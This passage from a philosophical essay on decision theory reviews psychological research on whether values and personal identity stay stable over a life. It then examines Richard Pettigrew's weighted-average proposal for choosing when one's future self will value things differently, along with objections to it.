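It is less clear what has shifted. The average correlation between two different measures of risk preference was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or lower. Random error explains very little of this disagreement, and Bagaïni and colleagues question whether the measures capture the same thing. A woman who starts describing herself as cautious may therefore still drive as fast as before.

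These correlations are also only loosely connected to the fixed-utility requirement, because they show whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everybody became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation could be perfect although everybody had changed. Aggregate figures can also miss change. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, gave a panel six related measures in three waves between 2013 and 2015 and found very high stability in the aggregate. That result is compatible with half the panel becoming more patient and the other half less.

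A person's answers can really change while her utilities for worlds stay the same. Suppose a woman would once have staked £1,000 on an even chance of winning £2,500, but refuses the same bet after having a child. She may always have given a very low value to worlds in which she has a child and can't pay the rent. Before the child was born, losing the bet would not have put her in one of those worlds, and now it might. A single lifelong utility function can represent both choices. The surveys count against the idea that attitudes to risk are fixed for life, but someone determined to keep utilities constant, as Stigler and Becker were, could fit constant utilities to all of these data.

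### Remembered and expected change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked participants how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected to change in the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. Quoidbach and colleagues call this an illusion because people seem to think they have just become the person they will always be.

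They also found that people overpay for future opportunities to indulge their present preferences. Erik would make this mistake if he paid £50 now to visit a theme park when he is ninety because he wrongly expected that he would still enjoy it. His error would be a false belief about his later tastes, and his utilities could stay the same throughout.

If people underestimate how much their values will change, some principles in the debate apply to fewer cases than one might expect. Desire Reflection compares a person's present desires with the ones she expects to have, so someone confident that she will keep her values can satisfy it today, even if they later change a lot.

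Jarrett (2013), in *“The End of History Illusion” Illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves instead of measuring actual change. Perhaps people predict their future change fairly well and exaggerate their past change. The sample was also not random, since Quoidbach and colleagues recruited participants through the website of a French television programme and from paid workers on Mechanical Turk.

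A survey that follows the same people for years avoids the problem with memory. Harris and Busseri used one in 2019 to compare the changes in life satisfaction that American adults predicted with the changes they experienced. Most people had either been accurate or expected too much change, whereas the illusion is to expect too little. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson disputed the result in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), suggesting that Harris and Busseri had looked at average trends and neglected differences between individuals. If two people predict no change, and one's satisfaction rises by two points while the other's falls by two, the average stays the same but both are wrong. Busseri and Harris stood by their conclusion in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020), again stating it as a finding about most individuals.

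Satisfaction is only indirect evidence about values. A man may become more satisfied because he has got what he always wanted, or because he has stopped wanting what he couldn't have. Only the second involves a change in what he wants, and even that may be a change of taste that leaves his utilities for worlds unchanged.

### Losing memories, desires and morals

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested whether people still regard someone as the same person after his values or other parts of his mind change. Each of 148 Americans read one version of a story about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car accident. In one version, he thinks and acts as before. In the others, he can no longer recognize objects, or he has lost his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim,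 from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

The average rating was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It was 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he had lost his desires. When he had lost his conscience, it was 4.8, the only average on the side of disagreement.

In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0% for "the same person as before" to 100% for "completely different now". Moral traits again had the highest average. Removing psychopathy scored 74%, and forgetting how to ride a bicycle scored among the lowest. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, successfully replicated the research and extended it to ideology and religion.

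Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, used a similar scale but asked 103 adults about changed beliefs. Participants imagined a pill that altered one feature of themselves, such as their view of whether murder is wrong, their view of whether abortion is wrong, the content of their saddest memory, or their favourite colour. They also answered the same questions about a stranger called Chris, with very similar results. Here are the averages from the three experiments:

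| | Memories | Desires or preferences | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strohminger and Nichols, brain operation (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Strohminger and Nichols, pill (0 to 100) | 39 | 40 | 61 |
| Heiphetz and colleagues, pill taken by oneself (0 to 100) | 36 | 28 | 41 for widely shared moral beliefs, 35 for controversial ones |

The columns of the table do not match the division between utilities and credences, so the table does not establish that people care more about constant values than about constant beliefs. Strohminger and Nichols kept morally charged desires out of their category of desires, and counted empathy for the suffering of others as a moral trait. But a utility function includes everything a person ultimately cares about, moral or not, so changes of value include some of the most disruptive changes in the table and some of the least.

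The belief that murder is wrong is also hard to classify. As with Blandine's view of what is worthwhile, losing it may change a person's credences if worlds settle what is right, or her utilities if worlds settle only what happens. Heiphetz and colleagues did not ask about ordinary factual beliefs, so their results can't show whether a new opinion about quantum mechanics would seem to change Frank more or less than a new ultimate goal would seem to change Flora.

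In two further experiments, they found that the more people thought a change would affect someone's relationships, the more they expected it to change her identity. Someone is more likely to lose her friends if she stops thinking murder is wrong than if she changes her favourite colour. This may explain why changes in controversial moral beliefs scored lower than changes in widely shared ones, since people already get on with others who disagree with them about controversial issues.

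### Families of patients

Some diseases cause changes similar to those caused by the imaginary pills and operations. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people close to a patient, most of them spouses or partners. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

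Respondents rated how far they sensed that the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Combining this rating with three similar questions, Strohminger and Nichols found that frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity about 1.5 standard deviations more than ALS did, and a little under 0.5 standard deviations more than Alzheimer's disease did. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so their overall severity does not explain the differences.

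They then estimated each symptom's separate contribution. With the other symptoms held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived change of identity. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for memory loss and for changes in traits with little connection to morality, such as curiosity and humour.

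The evidence that memory doesn't matter is weaker than this suggests. Strohminger and Nichols measured memory in more detail among the Alzheimer's patients, and in that group alone the figure was 0.28 for memory loss and 0.52 for moral change. With only 114 patients, the estimate for memory was too imprecise to rule out chance, but it is not small. However, separate research agrees with the main result. *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* reports no correlation between memory problems and how continuous the relationship felt to people caring for a spouse with dementia.

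The respondents in Strohminger and Nichols's study came from online support groups and described the patient's character and identity in the same questionnaire. Someone who feels that she has lost her husband may for that reason describe him as less kind than he is. Because the study concerns illness, a relative who says that a patient has become a stranger may also be reacting partly to behaviour the patient can't control. Parfit stipulated that nothing had clouded the nobleman's judgement, so the nobleman's wife can't explain the change in her husband this way.

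### Changing for the better

Kevin Tobia tested whether the direction of a moral change affects whether people count someone as the same person. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues describe and repeat his 2015 experiment in *One—But Not the Same*. It is based on Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his skull. In Tobia's story, a similar accident turns a man called Phineas from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Two characters disagree about the result: Art thinks that Phineas is the same person, though changed, and Bart thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists and a different person has replaced him. Participants were more inclined to agree with Bart if Phineas had become cruel.

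Tobia's result suggests that people consider more than how far someone's values have moved. A change from cruelty to kindness is as large as the reverse, and the fixed-utility requirement forbids both. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, attribute the difference in judgments to a belief that everyone has a morally good "true self". On this account, people think that a cruel man who becomes kind is now who he really was all along, but that a kind man who becomes cruel is no longer the same person.

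Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported evidence for this belief in 2014. According to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online record of replications, Lee and Feldman confirmed in 2025 that people see moral improvements in others as truer to the self than moral declines. The effect was smaller than in the original study, with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variation explained) of 0.20 instead of 0.39. PCI Registered Reports, which reviewed the replication, adds that both liberals and conservatives thought a change reflected the true self more if it agreed with their own views. A socialist and a landowner might therefore disagree about whether the nobleman's change in middle age brought him closer to his true self.

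*Investigating the Moral Self* reports a finding by Prinz and Nichols that moral change, whether improvement or decline, disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. It also notes that the usual emphasis on morality is weaker or absent in people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy.

### The same person or a similar one

"The same person" can mean two things. If a friend comes back from a year abroad and you say she is not the same person, you mean that she has changed. If you met John on Tuesday and his identical twin on Wednesday, you did not meet the same person twice. Philosophers call the first kind of sameness qualitative and the second numerical. Whether Blandine broke a requirement of constancy is a question about numerical identity, since she can have changed her values only if the earlier and later values belong to one person.

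*Nothing Personal* (Starmans and Bloom 2018) argues that many experiments fail to separate judgments of similarity from judgments about whether someone is the same individual. It imagines Bob, a kind young man who becomes a thief and kicks dogs. People may say that he is a different person, but nobody thinks he needs a new passport. De Freitas and colleagues reply that similarity can't explain why decline seems more disruptive than improvement, because the change is equally large in both directions. They also hold that when relatives say a patient is gone, they mean it, and that a passport tracks only legal identity.

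Starmans and Bloom answer in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* that kindness could be the most important thing about Bob and he could still exist after losing it. They accept that people see a moral decline as a larger transformation, but argue that even a large transformation happens to one person. They add that legal identity depends partly on our ideas of personal identity. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body after Bob's death, we would give the patient a new legal identity, but we don't give one to someone who becomes immoral.

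Schwenkler and colleagues tested the objection by giving people Tobia's story, asking whether they agreed with Art or Bart, and then asking how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. They excluded 33 of their 301 participants for answering three or more. As in Tobia's experiment, the rest agreed with Bart more when Phineas became cruel (an average of 3.3 on a seven-point scale) than when he became kind (2.7). But 92% of those who read that he became cruel counted one person, as did 93% of those who read that he became kind. Both groups also agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character.

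The same method gave a similar result for Jim's operation. People were less willing to call the patient "still Jim" if he had no memories or no conscience, though this time the difference between those two cases could have been due to chance. In each version, between 86% and 93% of people counted only one person, and the figure was lowest when his mind had not changed at all. So when people deny that he is still Jim, they usually don't mean that somebody else has replaced him.

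Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, defend the earlier research in a different way. They reason that if people really think a loved one has been replaced, they should feel less obligation to the patient who remains. Their 290 participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped a loved one's brain with a stranger's. When both patients' minds were otherwise unchanged, 18% of participants said that neither patient was the real loved one. This rose to 32% when both patients had lost their memories and to 40% when both had lost their consciences. Participants were also asked which patient should get the only dose of a life-saving drug. 7% chose neither when the patients' minds were unchanged, compared with 5% when the patients had lost their memories and 23% when they had lost their consciences.

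In a second study, 288 people chose which patient to look after at home. This time the three groups did not differ reliably in whether they thought the loved one had survived. Losing memories and losing morals also reduced the sense of duty by about the same amount. Everett and colleagues say they do not know why the first result failed to replicate.

Even the first result has another explanation. People may think they owe less to a man who no longer cares about anyone while still believing that he is the man they married, as is usually the case in divorce. Everett and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of sameness can't be fully separated, since Parfit's psychological connectedness includes lasting attitudes and preferences, which make a person's stages similar as well as linking them. That is a fair point about Parfit's theory, but people who say there is only one Phineas, while agreeing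 that his character has been reversed, seem to have no trouble separating the two.

There may also be more than two senses of "same person". In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe points out that after the accident, a bank clerk would not tell the man that he can't withdraw Phineas's money because he isn't Phineas. The man is obviously Phineas in one sense, so Knobe asks what people could mean when they deny it. One suggestion is that they are using a second, evaluative sense, as when we say who somebody "truly" is. The nobleman's wife could use both senses without contradiction by saying that her husband is asking her to revoke the document and that the man she married would never have asked.

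The counting experiments support one assumption of the traditional view, that people, as we ordinarily conceive of them, survive even drastic changes in their values. The no-constraints view makes the same assumption, so the experiments give no reason to prefer one view to the other. The experimenters also did not ask participants whether Phineas was irrational to change. If they had, the answers would have been more judgements like those about Frank and Flora, which philosophers would still have to explain. Evidence that most people's values shift over a lifetime would not settle whether such shifts are rational, since most people also make mistakes about probability and nobody concludes that those mistakes are rational.

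## Choosing when one's values will change

Even if people may rationally change their values, they have to make decisions now that their later selves will have to live with. To calculate an expected utility, a person needs a utility function, and someone whose values will change has more than one to choose from. Pettigrew came to this problem through his own long indecision about whether to adopt a child. He expected to dislike much about a parent's life, but he had watched friends come to value time with their children above things they used to enjoy more, and he thought the same might happen to him.

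Suppose a woman facing this choice has the following utilities:

| | Life as a parent | Life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Her present self | 4 | 6 |
| Her later self, if she has a child | 9 | |
| Her later self, if she does not | | 7 |

Her present values favor remaining childless. But if she has a child, she will value her life more than she would ever have valued a childless one. (This makes the substantial assumption that the utilities of her different selves are on one scale.) The fixed-utility requirement implies that becoming a parent would make her irrational, but that does not settle what she should do, knowing that she would change in this way.

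### Looking for a single utility function

One answer is that her values will not really change. Pettigrew calls this the Unchanging Utility Solution. It extends Stigler and Becker's approach, and Pettigrew accepts it for changes of taste such as Erik's. He recalls his brother joking that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would eat it, and he hated it.

Redescribing every change like this is harder. Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer, which suits her present values fairly well, and joining the police. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would probably lead her to value conformity much more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. The most natural candidate for something she could value equally throughout is getting whatever she endorses at the time. The utility of a world would then be a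 sum over its moments, with each moment counting for more the better it fits what she endorses then.

This function can stay constant while her tastes, ideals and ambitions all change, because a world includes the history of what she endorses. This preserves the traditional view, but Pettigrew thinks the resulting advice is wrong. He imagines a writer, Chinara, who longs to have completed a novel but knows that she will stop caring about it once she has. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so on this theory all her work is worthless. Yet it seems reasonable to work towards something one values.

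The theory also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri would have to join the police if the fit was even slightly better afterwards, however much joining changed her. The prospective parent would have to have a child because 9 is more than 7, regardless of her present preference. Like Stigler and Becker's explanations, the theory also assumes constant aims that people such as Fernando may not have.

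Someone might instead defer to the values she would like to have. Giang values seriousness and not frivolity, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and spending time with his friend Gail would lead him to do so. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to the view that he should follow this higher-order preference. Pettigrew agrees that this suits Giang, but points out that higher-order preferences can change too. A woman may be content to prefer a childless life, then become a parent and be content to prefer parenthood. Appealing to third-order preferences would not help if those changed as well.

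He also doubts that higher-order preferences should always take priority. If someone believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C, she can restore consistency by giving up either opinion. Similarly, if Giang's preferences conflict with his wishes about them, he could become more frivolous or stop wishing to be.

On a third approach, there is one correct utility function, and a person's utilities are her expectations of it. Ralph Wedgwood defends something like this. As with Broome's formula, a change of values is then a change of opinion about what is valuable. Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is twenty and indifferent about joining the army. She thinks the correct value of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, and that a civilian life has a value of 5. By thirty she will be 90% confident in either the 9 or the 1, so a soldier's life will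 be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her. She thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, so the average value she expects to give a soldier's life is 5, the same as its value to her now. She therefore doesn't have to choose between her present values and those she expects to have.

Other people's expectations do not average out like this. Fernando's partner, Franklin, now prefers supporting health charities to supporting educational ones, but knows that he will reverse this ranking by the time he retires. He considers both rankings reasonable. If there is a correct ranking, he should treat his later opinion like another person's, as evidence that is only as strong as it is reliable.

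Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec to show how this works. Ten people assess the same evidence by different methods. Nine of them always reach the same correct conclusion, and the tenth, a different person each time, is wrong. Each person should therefore be 90% confident in her own conclusion. If she then asks one of the others at random, her confidence should fall to 50% if he disagrees and rise to 100% if he agrees. She takes his opinion into account without simply adopting it.

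Pettigrew thinks a single correct utility function would settle the problem of how to choose when one's values will change. He accepts that some things are objectively better than others, but finds it implausible that there is a fact about whether particle physics is more valuable than playing in a band, let alone exactly how much more.

### A weighted average

His own proposal treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group who must decide together, and it handles credences differently from utilities. Suppose someone has to decide for people who share her values but not her opinions. She can listen to all of them, revise her credences and act on the result. The others may think her mistaken, but they all want accurate opinions, and she has done her best to form them. But if their values differ from hers and she acts only on her own values, they can complain of unfairness,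 however well she understands what they wanted.

Pettigrew therefore uses only the person's present credences, but combines the utilities of all her selves. If u1, u2 and so on are the utility functions of the selves who exist in world w, the utility to use in making decisions is

U(w) = α1 · u1(w) + α2 · u2(w) + …,

where the weights α1, α2 and so on are at least 0 and add up to 1. He requires possibilities detailed enough to settle everything that any of these selves cares about, because a coarser description can lead to a different recommendation.

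If the prospective parent gives her present self a weight of 0.4 and her later self 0.6, parenthood has a utility of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.0 and childlessness has 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6, so she should have the child. If she gives her present self 0.6 and her later self 0.4, parenthood has a utility of 6.0 and childlessness has 6.4, so she should not. At equal weights, both options have a utility of 6.5.

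Pettigrew argues for using a weighted average because a compromise should be no further from anyone's attitudes than necessary. Suppose three friends give an evening at the cinema utilities of 3, 8 and 6, and an evening of darts utilities of 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is a poor one, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' utilities. If we measure distance in a straight line, as between points on a map, the weighted averages are exactly the proposals that avoid this defect. The argument does not support any particular weights over others.

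The analogy with fairness in a group also needs defending. Members of a group have claims on one another because they are different people with their own lives to lead. One could agree with Pettigrew that beliefs aim at truth and basic values do not, and still deny that a future self, who may never exist, can complain that a decision ignored her values.

### Comparing one self with another

The result for the prospective parent depends on the scale we use to measure each self's utilities. Suppose we moved the zero of the parent's scale so that her 9 became an 8. With a weight of 0.4 on the present self, parenthood would have a utility of 6.4 instead of 7.0, and childlessness would have the higher utility. In an ordinary group decision, moving one member's zero changes every option's utility equally, so the ranking stays the same. Here the parent exists only if the woman has a child, so the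 change affects only the utility of parenthood. We therefore need a common zero as well as a common unit.

Pettigrew considers several ways to compare utilities across different sets of values. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position, with that person's values, and asking which position one would prefer. But L. A. Paul argues that people cannot do this for experiences unlike any they have had, and becoming a parent is one of her main examples. Another method gives everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1. But a man could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures, because the ice cream would be further above the bottom of his scale.

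Things like chocolate and vanilla ice cream can't serve as fixed points for comparing Aneri's utilities before and after she joins the police, even if she values each as much as she used to. Every complete world in which she eats chocolate ice cream is also one in which she has a particular job, and her opinion of the job has changed. At most she can say that chocolate adds as much to a world as it used to, which fixes the unit of her utility scale but not the zero.

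Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in value with differences in value on the old scale. For example, Aneri might judge that a certain world has risen in value for her by exactly as much as two worlds differed on her old scale. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the zero and the unit. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them, but they seem hard to make well. Before the change, Aneri has to guess how strongly she will feel, and afterwards she has to rely on memory for how strongly she used to feel. People who overestimate how much they have changed, as Jarrett suspected many do, would set the scales wrongly.

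Paul's challenge also concerns ignorance. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without it and also changes what she cares about. Tasting durian for the first time does only the first, but having a child may do both. Pettigrew answers that a person can treat her future utilities as uncertain and use other people's reports to assign credences to them. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.8 that she would value parenthood at 9 and 0.2 that she would value it at only 3. The expected value for her later self is then 7.8. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.4, parenthood has a utility of 6.28, less than the 6.6 for childlessness, so a modest chance of disappointment reverses the decision.

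Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to the standard method, based on gambles, that Pettigrew uses to measure each self's utilities. On this method, if the best outcome has a utility of 10 and the worst 0, and someone is indifferent between a third outcome and a 75% chance of the best (otherwise the worst), the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. This assumes that a chance of something good is valuable only because it may lead to that good. But mountaineers value climbing partly because it is dangerous, and a safe climb would be a different experience. Randell argues that risk matters in the same way in many transformative experiences. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and may later be proud that she did not.

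One could reply that a complete world includes the risks a person runs, so its utility can reflect them. This doesn't fully defend the method, because a person who wins a world in a gamble has run a risk that she would not have run if she had been given it outright. Someone who values risks for their own sake may not regard winning the world and being given it as the same prize.

### Where the weights come from

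The prospective parent can justify either choice by setting the weight on her present self slightly above or below 0.5. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore offers little practical guidance. On Pettigrew's view, rationality places almost no limits on the weights except that they must add up to 1. He says more about which weights are reasonable, and recommends giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories, beliefs and values. This recommendation supports Fernando's decision to commit part of his pension to charity while he still wants to.

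Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, whose values will change in the opposite direction. She now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits, but in retirement she will want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory can accommodate this, but only because it leaves the weights open. (She recommends the book anyway, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.)

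Pettigrew credits Sarah Moss with a more basic objection, that a person's present utilities already include how much she wants to defer to her other selves. If the woman cares about what her later self will value, her 4 and her 6 should already reflect that concern, and an average would count it twice. Pettigrew answers that this holds only if utilities merely summarize a person's preferences. As a realist, he distinguishes what she values now from the utilities she should use for decisions. But realism does not settle what her present values include. She may already care about her later satisfaction as she cares about her friends', in which case the objection still applies.

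Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, defends a view on which the present self may have no special importance. He considers a person who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Bykvist holds that prudence depends on how someone feels about a life while he is leading it, not on how he would have felt about a life he never led. Suppose that if he marries, he will rate marriage 4 and single life 6, and if he stays single, he will rate single life 3 and marriage 8. On this view he should apparently marry, because 4 is more than 3, although he will wish he hadn't.

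Pettigrew's average respects part of this principle. The calculation leaves out the childless woman's later opinion of parenthood and the parent's opinion of childlessness. But it includes the 4 that her present self gives parenthood, though she is not yet leading a parent's life. If we leave out her present opinions for that reason, we compare 9 with 7, and she should have the child. This brings back the worry about Aneri, that a person would have to give up any value for one that was easier to satisfy. But Bykvist is asking what would be prudent, and a person may have reasons unrelated to prudence for keeping her values.

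### Do past selves count?

Blandine used to want to be a musician. If friends invite her to join a band on the day a university offers her a place to study physics, should that old wish count? Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. To test this, Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants a priest. If past values never count, it seems he should call one. Derek Parfit and James Griffin took this as a reason to let past values count.

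Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not changed. On his view, Bill still values facing death as an atheist, but fear is interfering with his ability to act on that value. The case of Brenda seems to confirm this. Brenda, also an atheist, sincerely converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and is then fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Few people would object if she called a priest, even though she has been a believer for only a few days.

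Pettigrew bases his own argument for giving weight to past values on gratitude. Roshni is undecided about university, and her late grandmother, who gave up her own interests to teach her, wanted her to go. Roshni may surely let this tip the balance, and Pettigrew argues that she must give it some weight. He applies the same principle to a person's past self. If Blandine's younger self stayed home to study while her friends went bowling, expecting nothing in return, then Blandine has benefited from a sacrifice and must give some weight to what her younger self wanted.

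Pettigrew regards this as more like a moral requirement than a rational one, and it would not apply to someone whose past selves had sacrificed nothing. Blandine also may not be able to repay the debt by joining a band. Her studying counts as a sacrifice only if she didn't do it to secure the career she wanted at the time. Pettigrew suggests she did it to leave herself a good choice later. If so, she could honour the sacrifice just as well by choosing physics.

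### Discounting by connectedness

Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future because one's psychological connections to it are weaker. The same idea supports giving less weight to the values of one's distant future selves. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that anyone who acts on this idea can be exploited. He sets aside ordinary reasons for wanting things sooner, such as interest rates and the risk of dying first, and asks whether weaker connections could justify caring less about later well-being that one is certain to enjoy.

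Suppose a woman weights her well-being on each future day by the proportion of her present mental states that will survive until then. Half of these states are memories and half are character traits. Each day, half of the remaining memories and a fifth of the remaining traits disappear, which is unrealistically fast. Her connectedness to her future self is then 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and about 0.32 after three. Putting off a pleasure from tomorrow to the day after multiplies its value by 0.68, but a further day's delay multiplies it by 0.72. The decline slows because the short-lived connections go first, leaving mostly durable ones. Ahmed compares this to a lump of fast-decaying polonium and slow-decaying uranium.

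Like a hyperbolic discounter, she therefore minds a delay more when it is near. If she discounts in the same way from each new day, she will reverse some of her preferences as time passes. Ahmed illustrates this with exaggerated rates. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, she values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

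Parfit thought that continuity counts as well as connectedness. Giving continuity its own weight makes matters worse, because it does not fade during a normal life. Suppose all of Alice's connections halve in strength every day. If she discounted by connectedness alone, each day's delay would multiply the value of a pleasure by 0.5. This discounting is exponential, so it would not make her exploitable. If continuity supplies half of her concern, her weights for the next three days are 0.75, 0.625 and about 0.56. The second day's delay then multiplies the value by about 0.83 and the third day's by 0.9, so she is exploitable again.

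Alice could escape if she became more patient at just the right rate as she got older. Ahmed sees no reason why the length of her past should affect her concern for her future. Pettigrew replies that her discounting may reasonably vary from day to day, because she will remember the day her child is born far better than an ordinary Tuesday. But he accepts that many people's days are alike, and that some people who discount as Parfit suggests can be exploited.

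He denies that this makes them irrational. Suppose someone prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon, and pays twice to end up with the ticket they could have had for nothing. Keeping either preference all day would have saved them money. But in other situations, for instance if they could choose only once, it might have led them to the wrong show by their standards at the time. There is a better argument against incoherent credences. If we average over all the bets a person might face, incoherent credences do worse than some coherent alternative however the world turns out. That argument requires a fixed standard for the value of the winnings, which a person with changing preferences does not have.

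This reply is less convincing for Alice than for the theatregoer. She always wants more well-being, and on every day she would rather have 60 and 60 than 50 and 50. Her trades, like the nobleman's two donations, are a loss by a standard that all her stages share. Her stages have reason to coordinate better, but it does not follow that any of them chose irrationally.

The weights in Pettigrew's theory raise the same issue, because someone who always favours her present self will change her weights as time passes. Aneri may insist on some autonomy when she joins the police and prefer less of it a few years later. She could prevent such reversals by giving each self in a world a weight that never changes. The utilities she uses to make decisions would then stay constant even as the values that go into them change, and in that sense she would satisfy the fixed-utility requirement. Pettigrew thinks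 the only principled way to do this is to weight all selves equally. He rejects equal weights as a requirement because they would alienate a person from her own decisions, making her count the wishes of a barely recognizable self fifty years away as heavily as her present ones.

### Reasons to care about one's later stages

The no-constraints view does not forbid a woman from caring more about her later stages than about strangers, since that concern is an attitude she has now. But if Hedden is right that a person's identity has no bearing on what she should believe or want, she cannot justify the special concern just by pointing out that the later stage will be her.

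She may simply have this concern, as most people do, in which case it belongs in her present utilities, along with her concern for her friends. Connectedness could also give her a reason for it, since a later stage will remember her friends, continue her projects and share many of her opinions. This reason would apply equally to the duplicates Lefty and Righty, and it would be weaker for selves whom a decision would change more. Suppose the prospective parent gives her present self a weight of 0.6 if she has a child but 0.4 if she doesn't, because having a child would leave her less connected to her later self. Parenthood then has a utility of 6.0 and childlessness 6.6.

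She also has reason to consider her later stages because her choices affect them more than they affect almost anyone else, and those stages cannot take part in the decision. The same reason applies to anybody who must live with the results, including the child she may have. Easwaran and Stern's account adds a reason to cooperate with later stages who share her aims.

These are mostly reasons to care how her later stages fare, which is different from giving weight to what they will value. The young nobleman could save money for his comfort at sixty, out of real concern for his older self, and still sign away the land his older self will want to keep.
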